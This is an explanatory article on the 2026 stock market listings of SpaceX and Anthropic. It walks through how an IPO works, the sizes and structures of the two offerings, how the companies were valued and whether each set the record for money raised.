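# The Anthropic and SpaceX stock market listings of 2026

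## What are Anthropic and SpaceX, and how does a company list its shares?

In 2026 two developers of advanced artificial intelligence sold shares to the public for the first time, in the two largest stock market listings on record. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which also owns the AI developer xAI, raised $75 billion, and its shares began trading on June 12. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, followed on November 19. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*, reported that Anthropic raised $107.3 billion. That total combines $81.3 billion from the initial public offering (IPO), the sale to the public, with $26 billion from a private placement, a sale of shares to a few chosen companies. The total later rose to $119.5 billion because the banks running the IPO used their right to buy more shares (Anthropic, 2026).

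### Anthropic

Former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely. They released Claude in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Most of that probably came from businesses rather than individual subscribers, though NPR found only indirect evidence for this in the company's filing.

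Press coverage of Anthropic often uses a different measure, run-rate revenue, which projects a recent month's or quarter's sales over a full year. *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* (Fiegerman, 2026) put the run rate at $4 billion in July 2025 and reported that the company expected it to pass $50 billion by mid-2026. For a company growing this fast, the run rate is well above revenue for the past twelve months. It also assumes that customers will keep buying at the recent pace.

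Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold just over half the votes on most other matters.

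### SpaceX and its merger with xAI

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002. Its rockets have carried more than 80% of the mass launched into orbit worldwide each year since 2023, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its Starlink network of about 9,600 satellites had 10.3 million internet subscribers at the end of March 2026. Until that winter, rocket launches and Starlink were essentially the company's whole business.

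On February 2, 2026, SpaceX acquired xAI, which Musk had started in 2023. xAI makes the Grok models, runs very large data centers in and around Memphis, and had absorbed the social network X in March 2025. SpaceX has since renamed the AI business SpaceXSI. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) reported that xAI investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. At those values, xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company. The News noted that, by LSEG's data, it was the largest merger ever, ahead of Vodafone's $203 billion purchase of Mannesmann in 2000.

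Some xAI executives could take $75.46 in cash per share instead, according to GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*. Dividing that by 0.1433 gives a price of about $527 per SpaceX share. SpaceX split each share into five in May, so the merger price is equivalent to about $105 today. The public paid $135 in June, so an xAI investor who held on was up 28% on paper before the stock started trading. The $250 billion price should be treated with some caution because Musk controlled both companies, so it didn't come from bargaining between independent parties.

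The merger is the reason a rocket company's IPO counts as AI finance. SpaceX restated its past accounts as if xAI and X had belonged to it all along, and the 2025 figures look like this:

| SpaceX in 2025 ($ billion) | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space (rockets and spacecraft) | 4.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | 11.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
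| AI (Grok, X and data centers) | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 |
| Total | 18.7 | −2.6 | 20.7 |

SpaceX makes its money mainly from Starlink and puts most of its capital spending into AI, so investors who bought the stock for the rockets were mostly funding data centers. The AI business brought in 17% of revenue in 2025 but accounted for 61% of capital spending, a share that rose to 76% in the first quarter of 2026.

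In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to rent compute, meaning the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. That comes to $15 billion a year, nearly five times the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's whole AI business. After the first three months either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so the income isn't secure.

### The steps of an IPO

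A company that wants to list in the United States first writes a prospectus, on a form called the S-1, which sets out its business, accounts, risks and share terms. It can send a draft confidentially to the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and revise it in response to staff comments without competitors or the press seeing it. SpaceX submitted its draft on April 1, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and Anthropic submitted its own on June 1. A draft commits the company to very little. Anthropic's notice of its filing (2026) described it as an option to go public once the SEC had finished its review.

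The company then files a public prospectus, which SpaceX did on May 20 and Anthropic on October 26. The first public version normally leaves the number of shares and the price blank, as Fortune (2026) noted when SpaceX filed. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company must publish the prospectus and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts pitching to investors, which gives buyers some time to read them. The SEC reviews the company's disclosures but does not judge whether the price is sensible. Both companies' prospectuses carry the standard warning that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares.

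During the roadshow, executives spend a week or two presenting the company to fund managers. Around the start of the roadshow, the company fills in details it had left blank: the number of shares and, usually, a price range. Anthropic gave a range of $70 to $78, while SpaceX gave a single expected price of $135.

Meanwhile the underwriters, the banks that manage the sale, take orders from investors, who say how many shares they want and often the highest price they will pay. Altimeter Capital, an early Anthropic investor, told a conference that it had asked for $5 billion of the stock, its largest request ever. These orders aren't binding, and investors who expect to receive only part of what they ask for have a reason to ask for more than they want. Reports that investors ordered several times more shares than an IPO offered are therefore weak evidence of how many they would have bought.

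On the evening before trading starts, the company and its lead banks set the offering price, the price at which all the IPO shares sell. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that its offering price was $83, above its range. The banks then allocate the shares among the investors who ordered them. Anyone who wanted more has to buy on the exchange the next day, which is one reason new shares often jump when trading opens.

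The first trade takes place the next day, at whatever price matches buyers with sellers. The company receives the offering price, less the banks' fees, when the sale closes a day or so later, and it receives nothing from the trading. If the stock rises 20% on the first day, that gain goes to the investors who bought shares in the offering, and the company could perhaps have charged them more.

### New shares, old shares and two ways to value a company

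Several different numbers can describe the same share sale. Suppose a toolmaker has 85 million shares. In its IPO it creates 10 million more and sells them at $20 each, while its founders sell 2 million of their own at the same price. The company receives $200 million for the new shares, called primary shares, and the founders keep $40 million for theirs, called secondary shares. On the same day, a supplier buys another 5 million new shares from the company for $100 million in a private placement. A news report could fairly give the sum raised as $240 million, counting only the IPO, or as $340 million, counting the private placement too, although the company itself received $300 million.

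The banks also hold an over-allotment option, which lets them buy extra shares, usually up to 15% more, at the offering price within about 30 days. For the toolmaker, that means 1.8 million shares. The banks sell these extra shares to investors at the outset, before they own them. If the price then rises, they use the option to buy the shares from the company at $20. If it falls, they buy the shares for less on the exchange, which helps hold the price up. SpaceX and Anthropic both granted options of the full 15%.

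Leaving that option aside, the toolmaker now has 100 million shares, but few of them can be freely traded. Founders, staff and early investors normally agree not to sell during a lock-up period, which often lasts around six months. The supplier can't freely resell its shares either, because the company didn't register the placement shares for public sale. That leaves a float of 12 million freely tradable shares. Trading in the float sets the price for all 100 million shares, so a fairly small group of eager buyers can raise the value of the whole company, and the end of a lock-up can lower it. SpaceX's case was more extreme, as its IPO shares were about 4% of the total.

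The toolmaker's market value is its share price times the number of shares already issued, so at $20 a share and 100 million shares, it is $2 billion. Suppose the company has also promised its staff options and stock awards that will turn into another 25 million shares. Counting those gives a fully diluted value of $2.5 billion. The larger figure is usually the better guide to what a new investor is paying, because the holders of those future shares will also be entitled to part of the profits. It slightly overstates the company's value, because staff must pay to turn their options into shares.

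The gap is large for Anthropic. At $83 a share, its market value was about $1.1 trillion and its fully diluted value was about $1.5 trillion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), citing Axios, correctly labeled the $1.5 trillion as fully diluted. AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026) gave the same number only as the company's value. SpaceX's figure of nearly $1.8 trillion counts only issued shares. Including its outstanding options and stock awards would add roughly 5%, for about $1.85 trillion. Comparing Anthropic's $1.5 trillion with SpaceX's $1.8 trillion therefore mixes two measures and makes the companies look closer in size than they were.

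SpaceX's issued shares include 1.3 billion restricted shares, about a tenth of the total, that Musk can already vote but hasn't yet earned. He gets most of them only if SpaceX both reaches a series of market value targets and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. At the offering price, the restricted shares account for about $176 billion of the company's market value.

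### Why list at all?

Both companies could still raise money privately. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, in a round that valued it at $965 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that it had raised $141 billion in total by the time its prospectus came out, and still had $131 billion on hand. It wasn't about to run out of money, but he put its compute commitments, the contracts that bind it to pay for compute in future years, at roughly $800 billion, far more than even the largest private rounds raise.

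The main attraction of a listing is access to what Fiegerman described as the widest possible range of investors. Index funds buy listed shares almost by definition, many mutual funds can put only a small part of their money into private companies, and most individuals can't easily buy private shares. A listed company can also sell more stock to the same investors later.

A listing also makes it easier for existing shareholders to sell. AI companies pay their staff partly in stock, and while a company is private, employees can usually sell their shares only when it arranges a sale. After a listing, and once any lock-up ends, employees and early backers can sell on any trading day.

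Listed shares are also easier to use to buy other companies. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, for $60 billion. If it went ahead after the IPO, it would pay entirely in listed stock, with the number of shares based on the average market price over seven trading days. At $135 a share, that would be about 444 million shares. While SpaceX was private, the two sides would have had to agree on what SpaceX was worth to set the number of shares. SpaceX has since bought Cursor.

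Competition probably affected the timing. OpenAI was preparing its own listing when Anthropic submitted its draft, and some analysts thought that going first could be decisive, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* (2026). They worried that investors might not want two giant AI offerings at once.

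## How did SpaceX raise $75 billion?

SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling 555,555,555 new shares at $135 each. The odd share count suggests that the company chose the total and the price first, then calculated the number of shares. Its banks took up another 83 million shares, so investors paid $86.25 billion in all. SpaceX took 72 days to get from its confidential draft to its first trade, while Anthropic later took more than five months.

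### From the draft to the first trade

SpaceX sent a draft of its prospectus to the SEC on April 1 and published the prospectus on May 20. An amended version dated June 1, SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), left the number of shares and the price blank. The company filled these in on June 3, when it offered 555,555,555 Class A shares at an expected price of $135 each. Class A shares carry one vote each, while Class B shares, most of which belong to Musk, carry ten.

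The roadshow began on June 4, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026). That was exactly 15 days after the prospectus came out, so SpaceX started pitching as soon as the rules allowed. On the same day it opened a website with a factsheet, the roadshow presentation, a video and case studies, as SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) shows. (A free writing prospectus is marketing material that a company files with the SEC alongside the main document.)

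On June 11 the SEC declared the registration effective, which allowed the sale to go ahead, and SpaceX confirmed the price that evening. By then investors had had 22 days to study the accounts of a company that had absorbed xAI only in February, and they had known the price for eight of those days. Trading began on Nasdaq on June 12 under the ticker SPCX. The first trades were at $150, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026). The sale closed on June 15.

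### One price instead of a range

SpaceX set a single share price and stuck to it. Quartz (2026) described this as bypassing the method used in most US offerings, in which the company markets a price range and investors' orders settle the final price. When the price is fixed, strong demand can't push it up, so the banks have to ration the shares.

A fixed price can cost the seller money. At the $150 opening price, the IPO shares were worth about $9.6 billion more than investors had paid. SpaceX probably couldn't have collected all of that, because only a limited number of shares trade on the first morning, and selling 639 million at once might have required a lower price. By early August the shares had fallen to $125, so the $135 IPO price no longer looked low. The fixed price did give buyers more certainty, and it may have made it simpler to offer shares to the public in several countries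 at the same time.

SpaceX told investors that it had negotiated the price with its lead banks, considering market conditions, its prospects, its recent results and the valuations of similar companies. This standard wording doesn't explain why the price was $135. The nearest thing to an earlier price was the roughly $105 a share used in the xAI merger. SpaceX was still using about that price when it bought back about 660,000 Class A shares, at an average of $105.32, between the end of March and May 11, a month before the public offering.

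The price might have risen partly because SpaceX signed its compute contract with Anthropic in May, and partly because investors will usually pay more for shares they can easily resell. But neither the merger nor the buyback tested what outside investors would pay, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase reflected better prospects.

### What SpaceX sold and what it received

All the shares in the IPO were new, including those in the over-allotment option. No existing holder sold any, and apart from fees and expenses all the money went to SpaceX. Here are the terms with and without the option:

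| | Without the option | With the option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares sold | 555,555,555 | 638,888,888 |
| Paid by investors | $75.0 billion | $86.25 billion |
| Received by SpaceX after costs | $74.4 billion | $85.7 billion |
| Share of the company sold | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Market value at $135 | $1.77 trillion | $1.78 trillion |

The market value is based on about 13.1 billion shares, including both Class A and Class B. Reuters calculated that SpaceX would start trading as the seventh most valuable company listed in the United States.

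With the stock trading well above $135, the banks exercised their over-allotment option, known as a "greenshoe," in full by the June 15 closing. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) reported the new total of $85.7 billion the same day.

SpaceX sold 638,888,888 shares at $135 each, raising $86.25 billion before costs and $85.7 billion after them. *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) mistakenly gives $85.7 billion as the gross proceeds. The company's prospectus had given that figure as the amount SpaceX would keep after costs, and SiliconANGLE (2026) also treated it as net in its report on the company's August results.

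SpaceX's offering was a record at the time, with or without its over-allotment shares. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026) put the previous record, set by the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2019, at $29.4 billion. That figure includes Aramco's over-allotment shares, so it should be compared with SpaceX's total including its own, $86.25 billion, which is almost three times as much.

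Existing shareholders accepted unusually varied lock-ups. Musk agreed not to sell for 366 days. Several other shareholders agreed to hold some of their shares until SpaceX published its second-quarter 2027 results, with partial releases from early that year. Most of the remaining shares had a 180-day lock-up, but holders could sell up to a fifth of them shortly after the first quarterly results in August. Staggering the releases was presumably meant to stop billions of shares from reaching the market on one day.

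### The banks, the countries and the exchange

The cover of the June 3 prospectus lists 23 banks, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The closing announcement lists 22, without Allen & Company. The group was large, although Facebook used more than 30 banks for a much smaller IPO in 2012. Several of SpaceX's banks are strong in their home markets outside the United States, including BTG Pactual in Brazil, Mirae in South Korea, Mizuho in Japan and Macquarie in Australia.

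The banks charged SpaceX an unusually low fee. They earned $0.90 a share, or $500 million, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the main terms of the final prospectus. The figure is consistent with SpaceX's own estimate of its net proceeds. The fee was 0.67% of the offering price, whereas banks commonly charge about 7% on far smaller US IPOs. The banks also agreed to take no fee on the over-allotment shares, which saved SpaceX $75 million. They had good reason to accept a low fee from a company that was likely to need more financing, and SpaceX completed a $25 billion bond sale less than two weeks after the IPO.

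All ten lead banks also had a role, through affiliates, in a bridge loan that SpaceX took out in March. A bridge loan is a short-term loan that covers a borrower until it raises longer-term money. Morgan Stanley had also advised SpaceX on buying xAI. A lender benefits when its borrower raises a lot of cash, so these banks weren't impartial about whether the IPO was a good idea. Such overlaps are common in large offerings, and SpaceX disclosed these.

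American companies usually sell IPO shares abroad only to professional investors. SpaceX also made public offers in several other countries to reach individual investors, although its shares trade only in the United States. *SpaceX $75 billion IPO* (2026), by Davis Polk, one of the law firms on the deal, describes it as the first US IPO with simultaneous public offerings in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. SpaceX also made a public offering in Switzerland. It had to prepare separate documents for several regulators while the SEC was still reviewing the American prospectus. For example, it submitted its Japanese registration on May 27 and amended it three times before it took effect on June 12.

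SpaceX chose Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange, with a second listing on Nasdaq Texas, a sister exchange in the state where SpaceX is based. A new Nasdaq rule may have been one attraction. *SpaceX's IPO filing*, a news report from May, explained that the rule would put SpaceX into the Nasdaq-100 index after only 15 trading days, and that funds tracking the index would then have to buy the stock.

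### AI as the reason to buy

Investors knew SpaceX for its rockets, but its prospectus put most of the future in AI. SpaceX estimated its total addressable market, roughly the sales it could make if it won every possible customer, at $28.5 trillion. It called this the largest such market in human history. The estimate leaves out China and Russia and breaks down as follows:

| Market | SpaceX's estimate | Share of total |
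| --- | --- | --- |
| Space | $0.37 trillion | 1% |
| Connectivity | $1.6 trillion | 6% |
| AI for businesses | $22.7 trillion | 80% |
| Other AI (infrastructure, subscriptions and advertising) | $3.8 trillion | 13% |

The total is close to the annual output of the whole US economy. Market totals like this are little help in valuing a company, because they don't show how much of the market it will win. SpaceX's AI revenue in 2025 was about 1/8,000 of its supposed market. The largest item in the total depends on AI doing much of the world's office work, and SpaceX's most ambitious product for this, Macrohard, was still in development. Macrohard is a joint project with Tesla, Musk's car company, to build AI agents that can do the work of an entire software company.

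SpaceX's more serious argument was that AI models improve with more compute, both in training and when producing answers, so the winners in AI will be the companies that can add compute fastest and most cheaply. It claimed an advantage in building data centers. It brought the first part of Colossus, its original Memphis data center, online in 122 days and the first part of Colossus II in 91, compared with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt project.

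The speed is impressive, but the comparison somewhat favors SpaceX because the two-year benchmark is for building on an empty site, while Colossus went into the shell of an existing factory. The two sites together had about one gigawatt of computing capacity, and SpaceX believed they were the largest AI training clusters in the world.

SpaceX then argued that electricity would run short on Earth. US power generation barely grew between 2008 and 2023, and has grown by less than 3% a year since. Solar panels in orbit can produce more than five times as much energy for their area as panels on the ground, because the sunlight is nearly constant and there is no atmosphere in the way. SpaceX therefore plans to put AI chips on satellites, launch them on its Starship rocket and connect them through Starlink. If this works, it would combine the company's three businesses into something rivals would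 struggle to copy.

The prospectus set a goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing capacity a year. SpaceX assumed 100 kilowatts per metric ton, so it would need to lift a million tons a year, about 450 times what it put into orbit in 2025. The current version of Starship is designed to carry 100 tons, which would mean 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day. A planned larger version would halve the number of flights. When investors placed their orders, Starship had made 12 test flights and hadn't yet begun delivering payloads to orbit.

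SpaceX told investors that it could launch the first AI satellites as early as 2028. By August it was planning to launch them in 2027, Michigan Public reported. Launching a few by then seems possible, but would be little evidence of whether the company can reach 100 gigawatts a year or beat the cost of data centers on the ground. SpaceX warned that orbital computing may never be commercially viable.

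SpaceX also pointed to its own models and users. It reported that Grok had reached the level of the best models on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, within two years of its first release, faster than its competitors. This is evidence that xAI caught up quickly, but not that Grok is now better than rival models. Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, but only 117 million of them had used Grok's AI features. The number using those features had grown quickly, from 89 million in December.

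SpaceX also pitched investors on its record. It had raised just over $9 billion of equity since 2002 to build its rocket and Starlink businesses, and it presented AI as the next business to go from heavy investment to profit. What it built with that money seems to justify some trust in its management. But the AI business spent more than $9 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 alone, and its revenue grew by only 12.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, compared with 32% for Starlink's division. SpaceX attributed part of the slow growth to a rebuild of X's advertising system, which temporarily hurt sales.

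The profit measure SpaceX used to make this case also suits rockets better than AI. It is a version of earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, so it leaves out the declining value of the company's chips. In the first quarter, the AI business lost $0.6 billion by this measure and $2.5 billion after depreciation and other excluded costs. Even by the measure that excludes these costs, SpaceX expected lasting profits to take several years.

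The quickest way to improve those figures was to rent out compute. SpaceX's deal with Anthropic, a competitor in AI, covers about 325,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus and Colossus II, and SpaceX told investors to expect more contracts of this kind. It presented the arrangement as flexible because it could use the chips for Grok or sell access to them, whichever paid better. A skeptic could reply that a company with a leading model would have found it more valuable to keep the chips for itself. In August, SpaceX's finance chief credited the new compute agreements with leading a significant improvement in profit margins, SiliconANGLE reported. This was the first clear financial success of SpaceX's AI business after the IPO, and it came largely from the Anthropic deal.

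## How did Anthropic raise $107 billion, and is it the record?

The $107.3 billion was the total on November 18, when Anthropic set its offering price. It came from 980 million shares sold to the public at $83 each and $26 billion of shares that seven companies bought privately. Two days later the banks bought another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $119.5 billion. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion of that before fees, and its founders received the rest. The public sale, including the banks' shares, came to $93.5 billion. That makes it the largest IPO on record, about 8% larger than SpaceX's.

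### From the draft to the first trade

Anthropic sent its draft prospectus to the SEC on June 1, four days after announcing a $65 billion private funding round. It told the public very little at the time. It had not set a price or a number of shares, and the sale would depend on market conditions. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 147 days after submitting the draft, while SpaceX had taken 49 days to do the same. Some of the difference may be because Anthropic had to explain an unusual structure with five classes of common stock.

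From then on, SEC rules set much of the calendar. FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?* (2026), a forecast from before the sale, explained that the roadshow couldn't start until November 10, 15 days after the prospectus came out. But the accounts in that prospectus ended on June 30 and would be too old to use from November 12. Two days isn't enough to market an offering of this size, so Anthropic had to add its third-quarter accounts first.

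Anthropic published its prospectus in early November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million had turned into a loss in the third quarter. If Anthropic had published a few weeks earlier, it might have been able to sell the shares on accounts that ended with a profitable quarter. Instead, investors had about two weeks to consider the loss before committing.

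Anthropic began its roadshow on November 10, the first day the rules allowed, and set the price on November 18. FutureSearch had identified that date as the start of the earliest realistic window. Trading opened on Nasdaq on November 19 under the ticker ANT, and the sale closed on November 20.

### More shares at a higher price

Anthropic's offering would not have broken the record on the terms proposed at the start of its roadshow. Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of that range, and Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO* described it as potentially the second-largest IPO ever. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026) calculated $64.35 billion at the top of the range. If the banks had also bought all the extra shares then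 available to them at that price, the total would have been $74 billion, $1 billion less than SpaceX raised without its own extra shares.

Demand was strong. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that, two days into the roadshow, orders already came to several times the shares on offer. By pricing, institutional investors had ordered about $400 billion of stock, according to a CNBC report that Stanciuc cited. Some of these orders may have carried price limits. But even if investors didn't really want three-quarters of what they ordered, the remaining $100 billion would have covered the whole public sale.

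Anthropic responded to the demand by adding 155 million new shares, an increase of 19%, and setting the price at $83, 12% above the middle of the price range and 6% above the top. These changes increased the offering by a third, from the planned $61 billion to $81.3 billion.

The added shares did more to secure the record than the higher price. At $83, the original 825 million shares would have raised $68.5 billion, less than SpaceX's $75 billion. At $78, the top of the price range, the enlarged offering would have raised $76.4 billion, slightly more than SpaceX.

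A company can enlarge an offering this late because an SEC rule lets it register a limited amount of additional stock in a short second filing that takes effect at once. Anthropic made such a filing on the day it set the price.

Unlike SpaceX's fixed price, Anthropic's price range let demand affect the final price, and the 980 million shares sold for $8.8 billion more than they would have at $74. Some of that gain may only reflect a cautious starting range, which companies often set in the hope of raising it later. It's hard to tell how much of the extra money came from using a range without knowing what Anthropic privately expected.

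The price also rose while the market was falling. The Nasdaq had dropped more than 11% since early October, NPR reported. Shares in chipmakers and cloud companies were under particular pressure, and Jensen Huang had suddenly resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to AsiaOne. Investors apparently treated Anthropic differently from the companies that supply it.

The ten banks at the top of Anthropic's list, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, had recent experience with an offering this large, because the same ten led SpaceX's sale five months earlier. Both final lists contain 22 banks, but most of the junior ones differ.

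### The price against the May round

The private investors who bought in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Its market value at the offering price was 14% higher, at $1.1 trillion, and its fully diluted value was 55% higher, at $1.5 trillion, but neither percentage is the gain a May investor made.

The price per share is the reliable comparison, and Stanciuc put it at about 41% above the May price. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the May price as $589.01. The two figures are consistent if Anthropic has since split each share into ten, which would make the May price $58.90 in today's shares.

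That price also shows why the other two comparisons are flawed. Dividing the May valuation of $965 billion by $58.90 gives about 16.4 billion shares, but Anthropic had issued only around 13 billion even after the IPO. The May valuation must therefore have included options and stock awards, so it can't fairly be compared with the $1.1 trillion figure, which excludes them.

The $1.5 trillion includes them, but it also includes well over a billion shares that Anthropic created in November and sold for cash. When a company sells $105 billion of new stock, its value rises by about that much because it now holds the money, but earlier shareholders are no richer.

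A gain of 41% in less than six months is still large. Forge Global lists $41.3 billion of the May investment at that share price, and those shares were worth about $58 billion at $83 each. In the meantime, Anthropic's revenue had grown 47% from the second quarter to the third. As with SpaceX, some of the rise in share price may also come from the shares becoming easier to resell.

### Where the money went

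The sums below use the $83 price and leave out the banks' fees.

| | Shares (million) | Amount ($ billion) | Who received it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New shares in the public sale | 956.4 | 79.4 | Anthropic |
| Founders' shares in the public sale | 23.6 | 2.0 | The seven founders |
| Private placement | 313.3 | 26.0 | Anthropic |
| Total on November 18 | 1,293.3 | 107.3 | |
| Extra shares bought by the banks | 147.0 | 12.2 | Anthropic |
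| Total on November 20 | 1,440.3 | 119.5 | |

On November 18, Anthropic stood to receive $105.4 billion of the $107.3 billion, with the rest going to its founders. Two days later, the extra shares raised Anthropic's part to $117.6 billion. Reports that Anthropic "raised" $107.3 billion were therefore slightly too high on the day and much too low once the extra shares were included.

The founders' part was nearly $2 billion, or about $280 million each on average, which is under 2% of the final total. Dina's report gave it as $1.75 billion, which matches the middle of the original price range. The higher final price added $213 million. The founders didn't sell more shares when the offering grew, so all 155 million added shares were new and the money from them went to the company.

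The placement worked differently from the public sale. Its total was already $26 billion when the roadshow began and did not change when the price rose. The number of shares is almost exactly $26 billion divided by $83, which suggests that the buyers committed fixed sums and received as many shares as those sums would buy. At $74 they would have received about 351 million shares instead of 313 million. The higher price therefore brought Anthropic no extra cash from these buyers, but the company gave up about 38 million fewer shares.

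The buyers were mostly Anthropic's suppliers of chips and compute. They paid the same price as the public for Class N stock, which normally carries no vote. Anthropic didn't register these shares with the SEC for public sale, and ordinary investors couldn't order them. This matters for the record because the $26 billion was therefore not part of the IPO in the usual sense, although the sale depended on the IPO price and closed at the same time.

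Anthropic's fees make little difference to the amount it raised. The October prospectus left them blank. If the banks charged the 0.67% that SpaceX paid, without the waiver SpaceX received on its extra shares, Anthropic would have paid about $0.6 billion on its part of the public sale.

### What the banks' extra shares added and removed

The banks exercised their over-allotment option after two days, though they had 30 days to decide. Basil (2026), in *Anthropic IPO haul rises to $93.5 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe*, reported on November 20 that this brought the public sale's total to $93.5 billion. The option had grown along with the offering, from 123.75 million shares at the start of the roadshow to 147 million at pricing.

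Using the option in full gave Anthropic another $12.2 billion at once. It also removed a possible source of support for the share price, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) pointed out. If the price had fallen below $83 while the banks waited, they could have bought up to 147 million shares on the exchange instead.

By then, the shares had already lost most of their early gain. They were at $84.51 in early trading on November 20, down 13% and less than 2% above the offering price, according to *Anthropic行使超额配股权 集资金额将达935亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. A bank that expected a further fall would have had some reason to wait.

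Anthropic probably welcomed the early decision. If the share price had fallen, the banks could have bought shares on the exchange instead of from the company, which could have cost Anthropic up to $12.2 billion. Investors who had just paid $83 a share might have preferred the banks to buy on the exchange, because that would have supported the price.

### Is it the largest IPO?

To make the comparison fair, the table treats the extra shares and the private placement the same way for Anthropic, SpaceX and the oil company Saudi Aramco, which held the record before 2026. The last column assumes that US consumer prices have risen by about 30% since Aramco's sale in December 2019.

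| $ billion, before fees | Anthropic | SpaceX | Aramco | Aramco in 2026 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public sale without extra shares | 81.3 | 75.0 | 25.6 | about 33 |
| Public sale with extra shares | 93.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 | about 38 |
| Public sale and placement, without extra shares | 107.3 | 75.0 | 25.6 | about 33 |
| Public sale and placement, with extra shares | 119.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 | about 38 |

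Anthropic comes first in every row. It leads SpaceX by about 8.5% in the first two rows, which count only the public sale. The percentage is the same with or without the extra shares because both companies gave their banks an option to buy exactly 15% more shares.

On the evening of November 18, Anthropic's IPO was larger than SpaceX's only if extra shares were left out. AsiaOne reported that Anthropic's $81.3 billion had eclipsed SpaceX's offering, and IANS's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) compared the same figure with $75 billion. That comparison was fair, since both figures excluded extra shares. But SpaceX had gone on to sell $86.25 billion of stock, the most that any company had sold in an IPO, which left Anthropic $4.9 billion short of the record. Anthropic passed that total only when its banks used their option to buy extra shares.

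Some reports compared one company's proceeds before costs with the other's after costs. 金融界, for example, compared Anthropic's $93.5 billion before costs with the $85.7 billion SpaceX kept after costs. Measured the same way, the gap is $7.3 billion, not $7.8 billion. The error doesn't change which company raised more from the public sale, since Anthropic's costs would have had to reach nearly $6 billion for it to end up with less than SpaceX.

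Including the placement makes a much bigger difference. NPR compared Anthropic's total of more than $107 billion with SpaceX's $75 billion, which makes Anthropic's sale look 43% larger instead of 8.5%. The $107.3 billion covers all the stock sold at the offering price that day, but it overstates the size of the IPO because almost a quarter of it came from seven companies buying unregistered shares. SpaceX's figure includes only shares from its public offering.

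Under Anthropic's first plan, the record would have depended on whether the placement was counted. With the placement included, the $61 billion offering would have come to $87 billion, more than SpaceX's final total. Law360 left the placement out and so expected Anthropic to come second. Anthropic now holds the record even by that stricter measure.

Aramco is far behind on any of these counts. Press reports give two totals for its sale. GovConWire (2026) gave $25.6 billion, which excludes the extra shares, while Asianet Newsable gave $29 billion, which includes them. The inflation adjustment is approximate, but prices would have had to more than triple since 2019 for Aramco's sale to match Anthropic's. Aramco itself received nothing, because the Saudi state was selling existing shares, whereas about 98% of the money from Anthropic's public sale went to the company.

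The Standard's *SpaceX IPO raises US$85.7 billion as underwriters exercise greenshoe option* described SpaceX's offering as far larger than any earlier listing. Anthropic beat it by a much smaller margin, by selling a larger part of a less valuable company. It sold between 8% and 9% of its issued shares to the public, compared with 4.9% for SpaceX and less than 2% for Aramco. SpaceX could have raised around $150 billion by selling the same proportion at $135 a share, if it had found enough buyers.

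Anthropic does not hold the record for the most valuable company at its IPO, because SpaceX was worth more, whether or not the count includes options and stock awards. Davis Polk claimed that record for SpaceX in June, along with the record for money raised. But SpaceX's value of $1.78 trillion exceeded Aramco's, which was about $1.7 trillion at its offering price, only in nominal dollars. Adjusted to 2026 dollars, Aramco's value would be about $2.2 trillion.

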